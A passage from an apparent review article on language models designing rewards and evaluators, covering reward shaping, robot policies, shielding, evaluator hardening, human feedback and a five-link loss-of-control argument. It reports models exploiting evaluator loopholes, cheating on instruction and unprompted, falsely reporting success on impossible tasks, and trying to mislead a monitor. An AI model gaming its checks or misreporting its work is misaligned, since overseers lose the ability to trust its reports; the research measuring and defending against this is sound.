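The first step adds γΦ(s₁) and the next step subtracts it. The same happens to every state in the middle, so after T steps only the two ends remain:

> γᵀ × Φ(last state) − Φ(first state)

If Φ is zero whenever an attempt ends, the total shaping reward is −Φ(first state). The agent does not control where it starts, so shaping changes every policy's expected score by the same amount and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

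In a hypothetical Door Key attempt with γ at 0.99, the agent picks up the key on step 10, opens the door on step 20 and reaches the goal on step 30. The value of Φ is 0 at the start, 0.2 while the agent holds the key, 0.5 once the door is open, and 0 when the attempt ends.

| Part of the attempt | Added reward, after discounting |
|---|---|
| Picking up the key | +0.181 |
| Carrying it to the door | −0.016 |
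| Opening the door | +0.244 |
| Walking to the goal | −0.035 |
| Reaching the goal | −0.374 |
| Total | 0 |

The agent gets added reward early, when it needs guidance, and loses all of it at the last step. An agent that holds the key until time runs out also ends with a total added reward of zero, so the two agents differ only in the original reward they receive.

Φ must be zero at the end, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* points out. If the program left Φ at 0.2 when time ran out after 100 steps, the agent would keep 0.99¹⁰⁰ × 0.2, or about 0.07, just for holding the key.

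Wang and colleagues note that a one-off bonus lacks this protection, even though the agent cannot collect it twice. If the door is already open, the agent doesn't need the key, but a bonus of 0.2 still makes it worth fetching. In a 100-step attempt, a ten-step detour to the key lowers the goal reward by only 0.09 before discounting. Ng and colleagues proved that, apart from rescaling the whole reward, any change without the potential-based form can alter the best policy in some environments.

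A language model can supply the potential, and its values need not be right. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, a model rates how close the agent is to its current goal, and the rating serves as Φ. In a three-state example, even misleading potentials 10 to 20 times as large as the real reward left the best policy unchanged. But this is guaranteed only if the value added at one step cancels with the value subtracted at the next. The paper's design lets the goal change partway through an attempt, say from picking up the key to opening the door, and its formula rates the new state by the old goal. The next step subtracts a rating of the same state by the new goal, so the difference between the two ratings stays in the total and the guarantee no longer holds.

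Even a correct guarantee that shaping preserves the best policy does not fix a flaw in the original reward. If that reward counts any delivery, and throwing the package is the fastest way to deliver it, throwing remains the best policy after shaping.

Training may also fail to find the best policy. The plain Door Key reward has no shaping that could change its best policy, yet agents trained on it rarely reached the goal on the eight-by-eight grid. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for several learning algorithms, potential-based shaping has the same effect as giving the agent different initial estimates of future reward. Good estimates speed up learning, but training may end before the agent unlearns bad ones.

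### Writing the required behaviour into the reward

A base reward often depends only on whether the agent finished the task. Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, had GPT-4o write additional rewards from a plain-language specification of how the agent should do the task. In one simulated task, a household robot moves apples and eggs from a table to a sink. According to the specification, the robot should alternate between apples and eggs, and keep away from a stool while fetching or delivering an egg.

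An ordinary reward depends on the current state and action, and here the state does not record which item the robot delivered last. The researchers' system, L2HR, therefore asks for two rewards:

> high-level reward = R(previous subtask, state, next subtask)
>
> low-level reward = R(state, current subtask, action)

The high-level reward can favour an egg after an apple, and the low-level reward can penalise approaching the stool only during an egg subtask. Splitting the reward into two levels also made the code more reliable. When GPT-4o had to write a single ordinary reward, it often invented a variable for the last item delivered.

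L2HR discards code that does not run and policies that do not complete the task. The table gives the share of the remaining policies that reached the maximum combined score for the task and the specification.

| Task | Ordinary reward | Two-level reward |
|---|---|---|
| Delivering rescue supplies | 12.5% | 69.2% |
| Moving apples and eggs | 0% | 62.5% |
| Making a salad in a set order | 10.0% | 92.9% |

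Thirty non-experts also watched videos from two of the tasks and rated them from 1 to 5. On the rescue task, the two-level policies averaged 4.64 and the ordinary ones 3.46. On the salad task, the averages were 4.47 and 1.70.

The rescue specification included a safety rule against entering hazardous zones while carrying supplies. Of the two-level policies that completed the task, 23% did not fully comply with the rule. L2HR kept them because its filter tests only whether the agent finishes the task. Putting a safety rule in the reward makes compliance more likely, but the rule still needs its own test. All of these results come from simulation.

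### From the simulator to a real robot

A policy that fails 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 100 independent trials in a row, so 100 trials without a failure are good evidence that the failure rate is below 3%. Equally good evidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. A simulator can run that many, but the result applies to the real world only if the simulator is accurate.

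DrEureka, from Ma and colleagues, prepares for inaccuracies through domain randomisation, in three steps:

1. It trains a policy in ordinary simulated physics, on a reward written with safety instructions.
2. It changes one physical property at a time, such as friction or gravity, and records the range in which the policy still succeeds.
3. GPT-4 uses these ranges to decide which properties to vary and by how much. It writes 16 versions, and DrEureka trains a new policy on each.

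The researchers then tried all 16 policies on the real robot. On the five-metre track, the four-legged robot covered 4.64 metres on average at 1.66 metres per second, compared with 4.17 metres and 1.32 metres per second for the human-designed set-up. In a second task, a robot hand had 20 seconds to turn a cube as far as it could. The DrEureka policies turned it 4.67 radians on average, compared with 3.24 for the human-designed policy, but held it for only 16.3 seconds, while the human-designed policy never dropped it.

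The policies needed real trials because each had trained under different physics, which made their simulated scores hard to compare. Ma and colleagues do not settle how to choose a policy for deployment without trying them all, so someone has to run unverified policies on real hardware, with precautions. When the four-legged robot learned to balance on a yoga ball, for example, the researchers loosely strapped it to a person standing in the middle of the room.

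The robot stayed on the ball longer in reality (15.4 seconds on average) than in simulation (10.7 seconds), probably because the simulation included harsher disturbances. By contrast, the simulated score was too high for the plain Eureka policy, which failed on the real track.

### Rules that hold while the robot runs

Tests estimate how often a policy fails, whereas a formal constraint is meant to rule a failure out. Temporal logic is a precise language for writing such constraints, including ones that involve time, such as "always stay at least half a metre from people" and "return to the charger at least every ten minutes".

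*Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) turns each violation of a linear temporal logic (LTL) rule into a penalty during training. The policy gets frequent feedback and learns to avoid violations, but nothing stops it from committing one later. The paper contrasts this with shielding, in which a filter checks each action as the robot runs and blocks unsafe ones.

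Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, use control barrier functions to keep a simulated robot within its rules throughout learning. The rules can even require it to visit moving targets whose paths it does not know. A barrier function h measures how far the robot is from breaking a rule. In its simplest textbook form, the filter allows an action only if:

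> h(new state) ≥ (1 − α) × h(old state)

Here α is a constant between 0 and 1. Suppose the robot is 2 metres from a person who is standing still, and it must stay at least 0.5 metres away, so h is 1.5. If α is 0.2, the next step must leave h at 1.2 or more, so the robot can move at most 0.3 metres closer. The permitted step shrinks as the robot approaches, so h never falls below zero.

Such a filter works the same way whoever wrote the reward, so it suits generated rewards, but Eureka and L2HR do not include one. A filter cannot repair a bad reward. If the reward increases as the robot gets closer to people, the robot will stay at the half-metre limit. Someone must also state the rule, and the guarantee depends on an accurate model of how the robot moves and on sensors that detect the person.

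### Making evaluators harder to fool

A formal rule is hard to write for many tasks, such as improving a program or answering a research question. Developers then depend on an evaluator, which an optimisation loop may exploit.

One defence is a second model that inspects whatever scores well. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, built this into Vesper, an evolutionary search in which coding agents write the programs. The task was to fit 26 circles into a square with the largest possible total radius. AlphaEvolve had reached about 2.636, but without the inspector, the highest score from Vesper's stronger model, GPT-5.2-Codex, was above ten billion. In the two set-ups with an inspector, it flagged 7.8% and 16.6% of that model's programs, and none from a smaller model.

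The scores published by Ishibashi and colleagues do not support their claim that inspection improved the stronger model's results. In all four comparisons, the best valid score with the inspector was no higher than the best without it. Inspection used part of a fixed budget, and a simple rule that discarded any score above 3 was enough to remove the false scores from the other runs afterwards. That rule would miss a false score of 2.64, which an inspector might catch, but the paper does not give the inspector's accuracy, so readers cannot tell how many exploits it missed or how many legitimate programs it rejected.

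Another defence is to repair the evaluator before anyone uses it. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) first measured how often evaluators could be cheated by telling three leading models to cheat on 1,860 command-line tasks. The models succeeded on 409 of them (22%).

The researchers then automated the repairs. They moved each evaluator into a separate workspace that the agent could not edit. One model, which could read the evaluator's code, looked for a way to cheat, and another wrote a patch. The system accepted a patch only if a reviewing model approved it, known honest solutions still passed, and a model could solve the task honestly from scratch. The cycle ran up to 15 times per task.

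A relatively weak model, GPT-5.6 Luna, did the repairs on 102 tasks from the benchmark Terminal Bench. The table shows how often the stronger Claude Opus 5 then succeeded, both when it worked honestly and when it was told to cheat.

| State of the evaluator | Honest attempts | Cheating without seeing the evaluator | Cheating with its code in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
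| In a separate workspace | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| After repeated repairs | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |

These figures measure how easily the evaluators can be fooled, not how often a model would cheat unprompted. They show that a weaker model can make cheating much harder for a stronger one. The weaker model needed to read the code to do this. When it couldn't, Opus 5's success rate at cheating with the code in view was 91.2% instead of 63.1%. Without checks on the patches, honest success fell to 71.2%, because many patches rejected good work.

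Much of the weakness remains after the repairs. When it could see the code, Opus 5 cheated successfully at least once in three attempts on 72% of the repaired tasks, and a model makes far more attempts than that during training. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judged which successes were cheating, so its mistakes could have made the figures too high or too low.

Developers may also want to know whether a model will use a loophole without being told to. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted loopholes in 21 text games and had a program record every use. Because the loopholes are in known places, nobody has to judge the model's intentions from a transcript.

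The 12 models were tested on four kinds of loophole and used them in 17.2% of sessions on average, with rates ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. In a separate experiment, five models generally cheated more as the games got harder. Forbidding cheating reduced it but did not eliminate it. A model that had used a loophole once nearly always did so again.

If a model avoids one kind of loophole, that is only weak evidence that it will avoid another. GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden file containing the answer, but it exploited a bug in the game's code in 28% of sessions. The method also detects only the loopholes its designers planted.

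### Errors that the training record cannot reveal

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that monitoring the training record cannot by itself expose any remaining errors in the evaluator, even if the record includes every answer, score and change to the model. The same evaluator could accept only correct answers in one world and some wrong ones in another. It would give the same rewards in both, so training would proceed identically and leave the same record, and a monitor that relied only on that record could not distinguish the two.

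Breaking the tie takes information from outside, which Moya and colleagues call an audit: someone or something checks whether an accepted answer is really correct. Their method uses audits to correct training. It starts from a simple identity:

> share accepted = share correct + share accepted in error

The method adjusts the model to produce fewer of the errors that audits have found, but only in directions that do not slow the growth of the total. If the errors fall and the total keeps growing at least as fast, correct answers must rise, provided the evaluator never rejects a correct answer.

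The researchers tested this on a small language model that had to replace digits according to a rule. The evaluator checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a wrong answer whose last two digits were correct. After ordinary training, the evaluator accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. With audits of every accepted answer, 97.2% were correct, and with audits of a random quarter, 95.2% were.

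The result for a quarter is encouraging because the proof assumes that audits cover every error the model makes. It also assumes that the audits are right. Auditing correctly is easy for strings of digits, but much harder for a research paper or a long piece of software.

### Who checks an evaluator that a model wrote?

A second model can check the evaluator and a third can check the second, but if all of them share a misreading, their agreement proves little. Merging models, as with K2-Horizon, can spread such a misreading. The proof by Moya and colleagues implies that the chain of checks must end in information that does not come from the evaluator, such as a human label, a measurement on a real robot or a known correct answer.

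Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, show how a loop can improve its evaluators while keeping a fixed standard to check them against. Their system evolves agents that do a task alongside evaluators that grade them. The evaluator stays fixed for a period so that scores remain comparable. At the end of the period, the system compares it with newly evolved rivals on a fixed set of examples with trusted labels, and uses the best one for the next period. It then deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator.

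The size of the labelled set limits how reliable this choice is. If each evaluator's measured accuracy is within η of its true accuracy, then:

> accuracy of the new evaluator ≥ accuracy of the old evaluator − 2η

With measurements good to 3 percentage points, a replacement could be up to 6 points worse than the evaluator it replaced.

For coding, the system added an evolving code reviewer to the usual tests. Its best agent solved 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for a search with a fixed evaluator. For scientific papers, which have no automatic test, a panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the evolved writer's papers and 21.8% of the baseline's. One of the four reviewers came from the same project, and no humans judged the papers. For mathematical proofs, the best evolved system averaged 4.33 out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a hand-built one, but produced fewer proofs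 that earned full marks.

The researchers also tried reward design, where they made the task harder over time instead of changing the evaluator. Agents wrote reward functions for a four-legged robot that had to walk forward past growing obstacles. The held-out test was to write a reward for jumping. All five searches with growing obstacles led to a policy that jumped, compared with three of five when the walking task stayed the same.

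In a post about the project, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues write that "the ground truth must remain" to keep the system from drifting. They acknowledge that keeping it limits the evaluator to what the labelled examples can measure.

Another weakness is that people usually choose the labelled examples before the search begins. If one program in 500 triggers a bug in the evaluator, a random sample of 100 programs will miss the bug 82% of the time. But a search that has found the bug will return a program that uses it. Checks are therefore most valuable on outputs the search has selected.

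Iacob and colleagues do something similar with their paper reviewers, some of which accepted AI-written papers up to 1.91 times as readily as human ones. When a new reviewer takes over, the system keeps the AI-written papers that its predecessor accepted and rewards later reviewers for rejecting them. A reviewer that rejected everything would do badly on the labelled human papers, so the search settled on one that was about equally strict with both. However, the system treats all of those earlier acceptances as mistakes, and nobody has checked whether some of the papers deserved to be accepted.

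## Where do people still need to decide?

Trusted labels, audits and trials on real robots all take people's time, so it matters where in the process people spend it. There are five main places.

| What a person can do | What the system receives | When it happens |
|---|---|---|
| State the goal | A task description, rules, reference material | Before the search |
| Supply F | A program or formula that scores results | Before the search |
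| Compare behaviours | A choice between two videos | Many times per round |
| Comment in words | A description of what to change | Usually once per round |
| Approve the result | A decision to use, test or reject it | After the search |

In most of the systems described so far, people supply only the goal and F. Several studies have tested what the other kinds of human involvement add.

### Comments and comparisons

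For the running humanoid in Eureka, F is forward speed. Ma and colleagues also tried replacing F with human comments. GPT-4 wrote one reward at a time, and after each training run the researchers described in everyday language what they wanted changed. They showed 20 students from outside the project two videos in random order, one of this humanoid and one of the best humanoid from the ordinary search. Fifteen preferred the humanoid trained with comments, although it ran about 26% slower (5.58 against 7.53). If viewers had no real preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time.

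F would have ranked the two humanoids in the opposite order to most viewers, so an automatic search would have discarded the one they preferred. However, the trial covers one task and one pair of videos, and the system's own designers wrote the comments. Ma and colleagues describe the slower gait as safer and more stable, but they base this on the videos, not on a measurement such as the number of falls.

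*REvolve* turns people's choices into the fitness function. GPT-4 writes 16 rewards in each of seven generations, and the system trains a policy on each. Evaluators watch pairs of clips lasting 30 to 40 seconds, pick the better one or declare a tie, and tick boxes for what was good or needs work. The system converts their choices into Elo ratings, the method used to rank chess players. Every policy starts at 1,500 and gains points when evaluators prefer it. In the standard Elo formula:

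> chance that evaluators prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

The researchers compared versions that used human feedback with versions that used a hand-written F and automatic statistics. A new group of evaluators rated the best policy from each version.

| System | Feedback from | Driving | Humanoid running | Hand opening a door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REvolve | People | 1,575 | 1,586 | 1,594 |
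| REvolve | Formula | 1,529 | 1,514 | 1,524 |
| Eureka | People | 1,499 | 1,557 | 1,522 |
| Eureka | Formula | 1,411 | 1,434 | 1,443 |
| Expert's reward | None | 1,397 | 1,407 | 1,415 |

Human feedback raised the rating by 46 to 123 points, equivalent to winning about 57% to 67% of comparisons. Some of this gain is expected, since people's preferences had guided the search. More surprisingly, the versions with human feedback also scored higher on the hand-written F, which the other versions had optimised directly. The evaluators' comments were more detailed than the automatic statistics, so the comments may explain more of the gain than the evaluators' choices do.

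The experiments used only two random seeds. A reward that the evaluators approved could still fail in other conditions. When the researchers used the best driving reward to train new policies in heavier traffic, the car lasted 135 of 1,000 steps on average, while a human driver completed all 1,000. They suspect the car's vision system sometimes missed oncoming traffic.

Real people are also less consistent than the simulated judges that many experiments use. In *ICPL*, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2026) had a language model write six rewards per round for five rounds, and a judge picked the best and worst video each round. With a perfect judge that read off the task score, results on five tasks were 27% better on average than with the same number of rewards and no feedback. With volunteers as judges, the gain was about 18%. Much of the volunteers' gain came from a quadcopter task. Without that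 task, the gains were about 21% with the perfect judge and 9% with volunteers.

### One comment per round

A person does not have to judge every candidate. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), a different team from Eureka's, split the judging between a model and a person. They wanted an agent for the racing game *Gran Turismo 7* that would "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship", a goal with no obvious formula.

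In each of four rounds:

1. GPT-4o writes ten rewards, and the system trains agents on five of them.
2. GPT-4.1 compares every pair of agents, using video and recorded driving data, and a statistical model turns the ten choices into a ranking.
3. A person watches the top agent and comments on it, and GPT-4o uses the comment to write the next ten rewards.

The person therefore comments on four agents out of 20, and on none of the other rewards. The researchers ran ten searches with each of three versions of the system. An agent passed if it spent no more time touching other cars or driving off the track than the worst of five copies of GT Sophy, Sony's expert-designed champion agent.

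| Rewards trained per round | Comments from | Searches that passed | Searches that beat GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | A person | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 1 | A person | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 5 | A language model | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The person's comments seem to have mattered more for good behaviour than the number of rewards did. Without the comments, performance tended to diverge between searches.

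The model judged pairs reasonably well, agreeing with people familiar with the game 74.1% of the time, compared with 78.5% agreement among those people. When the model had only video, as the people did, its agreement fell to 63.0%. The system also used the alignment score of Muslimani and colleagues to choose which five rewards to train. The score needed about 100 past comparisons to be useful, but the system had collected at most 30 by the last round, so this step probably did little.

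All the comments came from one of the researchers, who knew both the game and reinforcement learning. The experiment used a single car and track, and contact time is only a proxy for sportsmanship. The results show that a few expert comments can keep a search on course, but the experiment didn't test whether an ordinary player's comments would do the same.

### Goals that change after the first results

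People often find out what they want only after seeing what a system does. Bäuerle and colleagues call this "intentmaking" and observed it throughout their study of mathematicians using AlphaEvolve. Most of the mathematicians began with a brief description of the problem and expected to correct it. One had "deliberately" not thought for long about the set-up because it was easier to see the system's guess and fix it. The mathematicians typically ran short experiments and changed the problem or the score before committing to a run of several days.

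One exchange shows why this is hard to delegate. A mathematician wanted to slice all the edges of a shape with as few flat cuts as possible. Counting cuts gave AlphaEvolve too little guidance, because most changes to a program left the count the same. Partial credit for slicing most of the edges would have given more guidance, but the mathematician warned that, in this kind of problem, slicing 99% of the edges is very different from slicing all of them. A search with generous partial credit could therefore spend days improving answers of no mathematical interest. A member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested a heavy penalty for each missed edge, which would still guide the search but favour complete solutions.

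In one study, mathematicians using AlphaEvolve had exact, automatic scores but still had to keep revising them. This was reward shaping by hand, and it depended on knowing which near misses were worthless. The study had no comparison group, and its participants had ample computing power and direct access to AlphaEvolve's developers. People who pay for each run may revise their scores less often.

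### Can agents build the evaluator?

Agents could take over more of this work if they could decide what to measure. Li, Jin and colleagues (*Aligning Autoresearch*, 2026) tested this at Meta with AutoBenchmark, in which an agent builds a benchmark for other research agents. The agent chooses what to test, gathers sources, and writes ten tasks with reference solutions and marking criteria. Two models attempt the tasks, and the agent revises the benchmark over ten rounds to make it harder.

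Impossible or broken tasks would also produce low scores. The system therefore runs each reference solution first, and a model checks the benchmark against five criteria, including correctness and feasibility. Each revision builds on the hardest version that has passed all five. These checks caught faults that the scores could not reveal. In one version, the solvers could read files that contained the answers, which made the tasks look easy. Another version cited a book chapter, but the saved file was a university home page.

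Working alone, the agent produced a benchmark on which Claude Opus 5, a model held out of the loop, scored 98.0 out of 100. A benchmark that easy is of little use for comparing strong models. Li and colleagues then gave the agent either a one-sentence goal or a detailed specification with selected sources. The table shows Opus 5's scores, where a lower score means a harder benchmark.

| Subject of the benchmark | One-sentence goal | Detailed guidance |
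|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a rebuttal answers a reviewer's criticism | 83.1 | 65.9 |
| Avoiding research ideas that have already failed | 90.7 | 84.4 |

The benefit of a single sentence of guidance was less clear with other models. Nemotron, another held-out model, scored 80 on the rebuttal benchmark with no guidance, 81 with one sentence and 39.1 with detailed guidance.

Advice during the work also helped. On a third benchmark, about bugs that quietly make training worse, the agent had made little progress after five rounds. Li and colleagues then split the run into two copies and told one to set jobs that take several hours, use complete source files instead of excerpts, and test how the repaired code behaves. That copy produced a harder final benchmark, on which Nemotron scored 48.8, compared with 83.8 on the benchmark from the copy without advice.

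The evidence is weaker than these gaps suggest. Each benchmark had ten tasks, and each model attempted each task once per round. In the only run without guidance, the agent chose its own subject, which may explain part of the difference. The detailed guidance included selected sources, so the effect of the instructions alone is unknown. The same model, Muse Spark 1.1, built the benchmarks, attempted them, marked the answers and checked the quality. Li and colleagues expect agents to need less help as models improve.

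### How much is there to review?

Looking at everything a search produces soon becomes impractical. If a person picks the best and worst of K videos in each of N rounds, and then the best overall, Yu and colleagues calculate that this takes:

> comparisons = 2 × N × (K − 1) − 1

Their own set-up needs 49 comparisons. One Eureka search would need 149, and all five searches for a task (400 candidates) would need 749, including the choice of a final winner. If each comparison takes 70 seconds, the length of two typical REvolve clips, one task would take nearly 15 hours of watching, and Eureka's 29 tasks would take about 420 hours. That assumes only one opinion per pair. REvolve used ten evaluators per generation, each judging 20 pairs, so its seven generations required 1,400 comparisons for 112 candidates, or about 27 hours at the same rate.

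Short clips also miss rare faults. Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake at random about once every ten minutes. A 35-second clip has about a 6% chance of showing it, and someone who watches 20 such clips of the same car still has a 31% chance of never seeing it. Some faults are not visible on video. Yu and colleagues left a robot dog out of their human trials because people could not tell from the clips whether it was following its commands.

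Letting a model choose what people see, as in the Gran Turismo system, greatly reduces the work people have to do. But they never see the good agents that the model wrongly rejects, and a fault the model overlooks may reach the final round without anyone having checked for it.

Code and research records are even harder to review. AlphaEvolve can generate tens of thousands of programs in a run, many of them more than 1,000 lines long. The mathematicians in the study by Bäuerle and colleagues judged progress mainly from score charts, pictures of the results and short AI-written summaries, and seldom by reading the programs. The summaries gave only a vague idea of each program's strategy. They can help someone decide which program to open, but they could easily leave out a line that exploits the evaluator, such as the one that redefined the length of a list.

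HackBench, also from Li and colleagues, measures how well models can find such exploits for people. It contains 169 records of research agents at work, each with at least one instance of reward hacking. A typical record has 264 commands, only one of which is part of a hack, and more than a million characters, which would take a person about 12 hours to read at 250 words a minute. The model being tested must identify exactly which commands are part of a hack.

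| Model | Flagged commands that were hacks | Hacked commands found | F1, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.7% | 72.6% | 64.9 |
| Muse Wonder | 67.9% | 65.0% | 61.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 68.6% | 53.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4% | 33.0% | 32.3 |

A person who checked only the commands flagged by Opus 5 would have far less to read, but would never see about 27% of the hacked commands in an average record. Finding the exact command is harder than noticing that something is wrong, so these models may do better at raising a general alarm. But every record contains a hack, so the test does not show how often a model would wrongly flag an honest agent. In 128 of the 169 records, a language model inserted the hacks because natural ones were scarce. In early trials, agents rarely cheated when their instructions prohibited it, which suggests that a clear rule at the start can reduce later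 reviewing.

### Are people a safeguard or a bottleneck?

Researchers disagree about whether people should stay involved throughout the process. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, argue that AI developers should aim for "co-improvement", in which people and models do research together, instead of AI that improves itself alone. They expect this to be faster because people and models currently have different strengths, and because a capable partner could shorten the many dead ends that researchers have met on the way to past breakthroughs. They expect it to be safer because people who take part in each step can redirect the work, whereas an autonomous system might pursue a definition of success that leaves out human needs. The paper does not test these claims.

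They also argue that developers should train models specifically to collaborate. Li and colleagues, who include Weston, tried this on coding tasks in which a simulated user clarifies requests, changes requirements and reports faults. A four-billion-parameter model improved from 29.9% to 43.0% on a set of programming problems, half of them posed over several turns. The simulated users were modelled on real conversations, but the result does not show that real people would find the model a better research partner.

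Andrej Karpathy takes nearly the opposite view for work with a clear measure of success. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research* reports that he had spent months tuning the training of a small language model by hand, and that an agent then took one night to find improvements he had missed. He concluded that "you have to remove yourself as the bottleneck". Fortune (2026) quotes his prediction that leading laboratories will run swarms of agents and test the best ideas on ever larger models, while humans "(optionally) contribute on the edges". His own experiment involved only 630 lines of code, but he regards extending it to that scale as "just engineering".

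Much of the disagreement depends on how often a trustworthy measure exists. When one does, detailed human direction can make results worse, as it did in the weak-to-strong experiments when researchers imposed a fixed sequence of steps on the agents. But human guidance improved results considerably when the goal was sportsmanship or a worthwhile benchmark. Even a measure that looks objective can need a lot of judgement. The weak-to-strong agents exploited the measure they were given, and the mathematicians using AlphaEvolve kept rewriting theirs. Work "on the edges" may therefore include many of the most important decisions.

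The claim that human involvement makes research safer has less support. Apart from the limits on collisions and leaving the track in Gran Turismo, these studies measured the quality of the results and not their potential harm. The claim about speed may also hold only for a time, since Weston and Foerster themselves expect AI to outpace people in more and more areas. Once human help no longer improves the results, keeping people involved will slow the work down, and safety will be the only reason to do it.

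## Could models that design objectives contribute to a loss of control?

The strength of that safety reason depends on what could go wrong if people stepped back. In a loss of control, people could no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against human interests. A bad reward for a simulated robot is very unlikely to cause this, because people can delete the policy and start again. The concern is with objectives used to train general-purpose models, which may then write the objectives for their successors. The argument for this concern has several steps, each of which depends on the earlier ones.

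| Link | Support so far |
|---|---|
| 1. Models write objectives that train later models | Evidence for parts of the job |
| 2. Errors in the objectives pass the checks | Evidence from experiments; argument about work that is harder to check |
| 3. Training on them changes behaviour beyond the task | Evidence, including from a company's production training |
| 4. The changed models write the next objectives and pass the change on | Mostly argument |
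| 5. People cannot correct the drift in time | Argument |

The whole chain is less likely to hold than any one of its five links. If each link had an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones did, all five would hold 33% of the time. At 50% each, they would all hold 3% of the time. But developers keep training new models. If each generation independently had a 3% chance, the chain would hold at least once in 20 generations nearly half the time. These numbers only illustrate the arithmetic, since nobody knows the real probabilities.

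### Error, reward hacking and tampering

A model can write a faulty objective by mistake, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did when it mixed up a simulator's action numbers while writing rewards. Research agents were reward hacking, by contrast, when they resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. Deliberate tampering would go further, with a model secretly writing or altering an objective to influence how later models behave, for example by building an evaluator that favours answers matching its own preferences.

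Agents in the research experiments made many honest errors and committed many reward hacks. They came closest to tampering in the eight attempts in which they tried to mislead a monitor about their methods. Even then, they did so to raise their score on the current task, not to gain lasting influence over other models.

An independent check has a fair chance of catching an honest error, because nothing steers the error away from the check. Reward hacking is harder to catch because optimisation selects for whatever the evaluator misses. A tampering model could also plan around checks it knew about. However, the chain does not require tampering, and the best evidence for its early links concerns honest errors and reward hacking.

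### How much of AI development do models already do?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines and not their quality.

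The 80% figure also covers all kinds of code, so it does not measure how many rewards or evaluators Claude writes. More direct evidence for the first link comes from systems such as AutoGym, which builds whole training environments, and from the trial in which Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an unfinished version of a stronger model.

According to Anthropic, people still have the advantage in choosing which problems matter, deciding which results to trust and recognising dead ends. The company tested part of this with 129 moments from real research sessions in which the researcher had taken a wrong turn. Claude models saw the work up to that point and suggested a next step. Another Claude, which knew how the session had ended, then judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's step 51% of the time and the newer Claude Mythos Preview's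 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's next step had been strong, it preferred the models' steps about 20% of the time. So the newer model can often improve on a poor decision, but the test does not show that its judgement is better overall.

In *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement*, the AI researcher Lilian Weng (2026) expects people to keep specifying what they want. A harness is the software around a model that runs its tools, manages its memory and evaluates its results. Weng points out that clever prompt wording became less important as models improved, but the need to specify goals, constraints and evaluation remained. She argues that the evaluator and the permission controls should probably sit outside whatever the loop can edit, and that people should "move up the stack", providing oversight at the decisions that matter most. This would weaken the first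 two links in the chain, but developers can ignore this design advice, and in AutoGym a model already writes the evaluator.

### Why errors could pass the checks

The experiments described earlier leave little doubt that some errors get past checks. Agents found exploits that researchers had not predicted, and evaluators remained exploitable after repeated repairs. Errors also get through in ordinary software. Anthropic estimates that an automated review of every code change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. That would be a real improvement, because the checks in use at the time had missed all of these bugs, but about two thirds would still have got through.

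Whether this gets worse as models take on harder work is more a matter of argument than of evidence. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute consider a plan in which each generation of models does the research needed to show that the next is safe. They argue that even if no model is secretly working against its developers, the plan could produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong.

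The argument starts from the difference between crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, and fuzzy ones, where experts may disagree about what counts as a good answer. On some fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a laboratory test of honesty implies about a model's behaviour in the world, people's judgement is also wrong in consistent ways. Training on people's approval then teaches a model to produce work that looks right to them, so the remaining mistakes tend to be the ones people miss. Models may also make mistakes that a human reviewer would not think to look for. For instance, an agent might reveal to a model that it is being tested by naming a file "scheming_test.py".

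More evidence may not help much if it all rests on the same assumption. Suppose ten studies each indicate that a model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten were wrong would be one in ten billion. But if they shared an assumption that had a 5% chance of being false, and its failure would invalidate them all, the chance would be at least 5%. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to be worse when AI models do the research, because copies of a model share weights and training data.

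The problem grows once agents write their own metrics, because a flaw in a metric affects all the research that optimises it. Bowkis and colleagues concede that many current errors are relatively easy to catch. They cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. The developers could measure these rates because they knew the tasks were impossible, but researchers can't check results this way when the answer to their question is unknown.

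### When a hack changes more than the task

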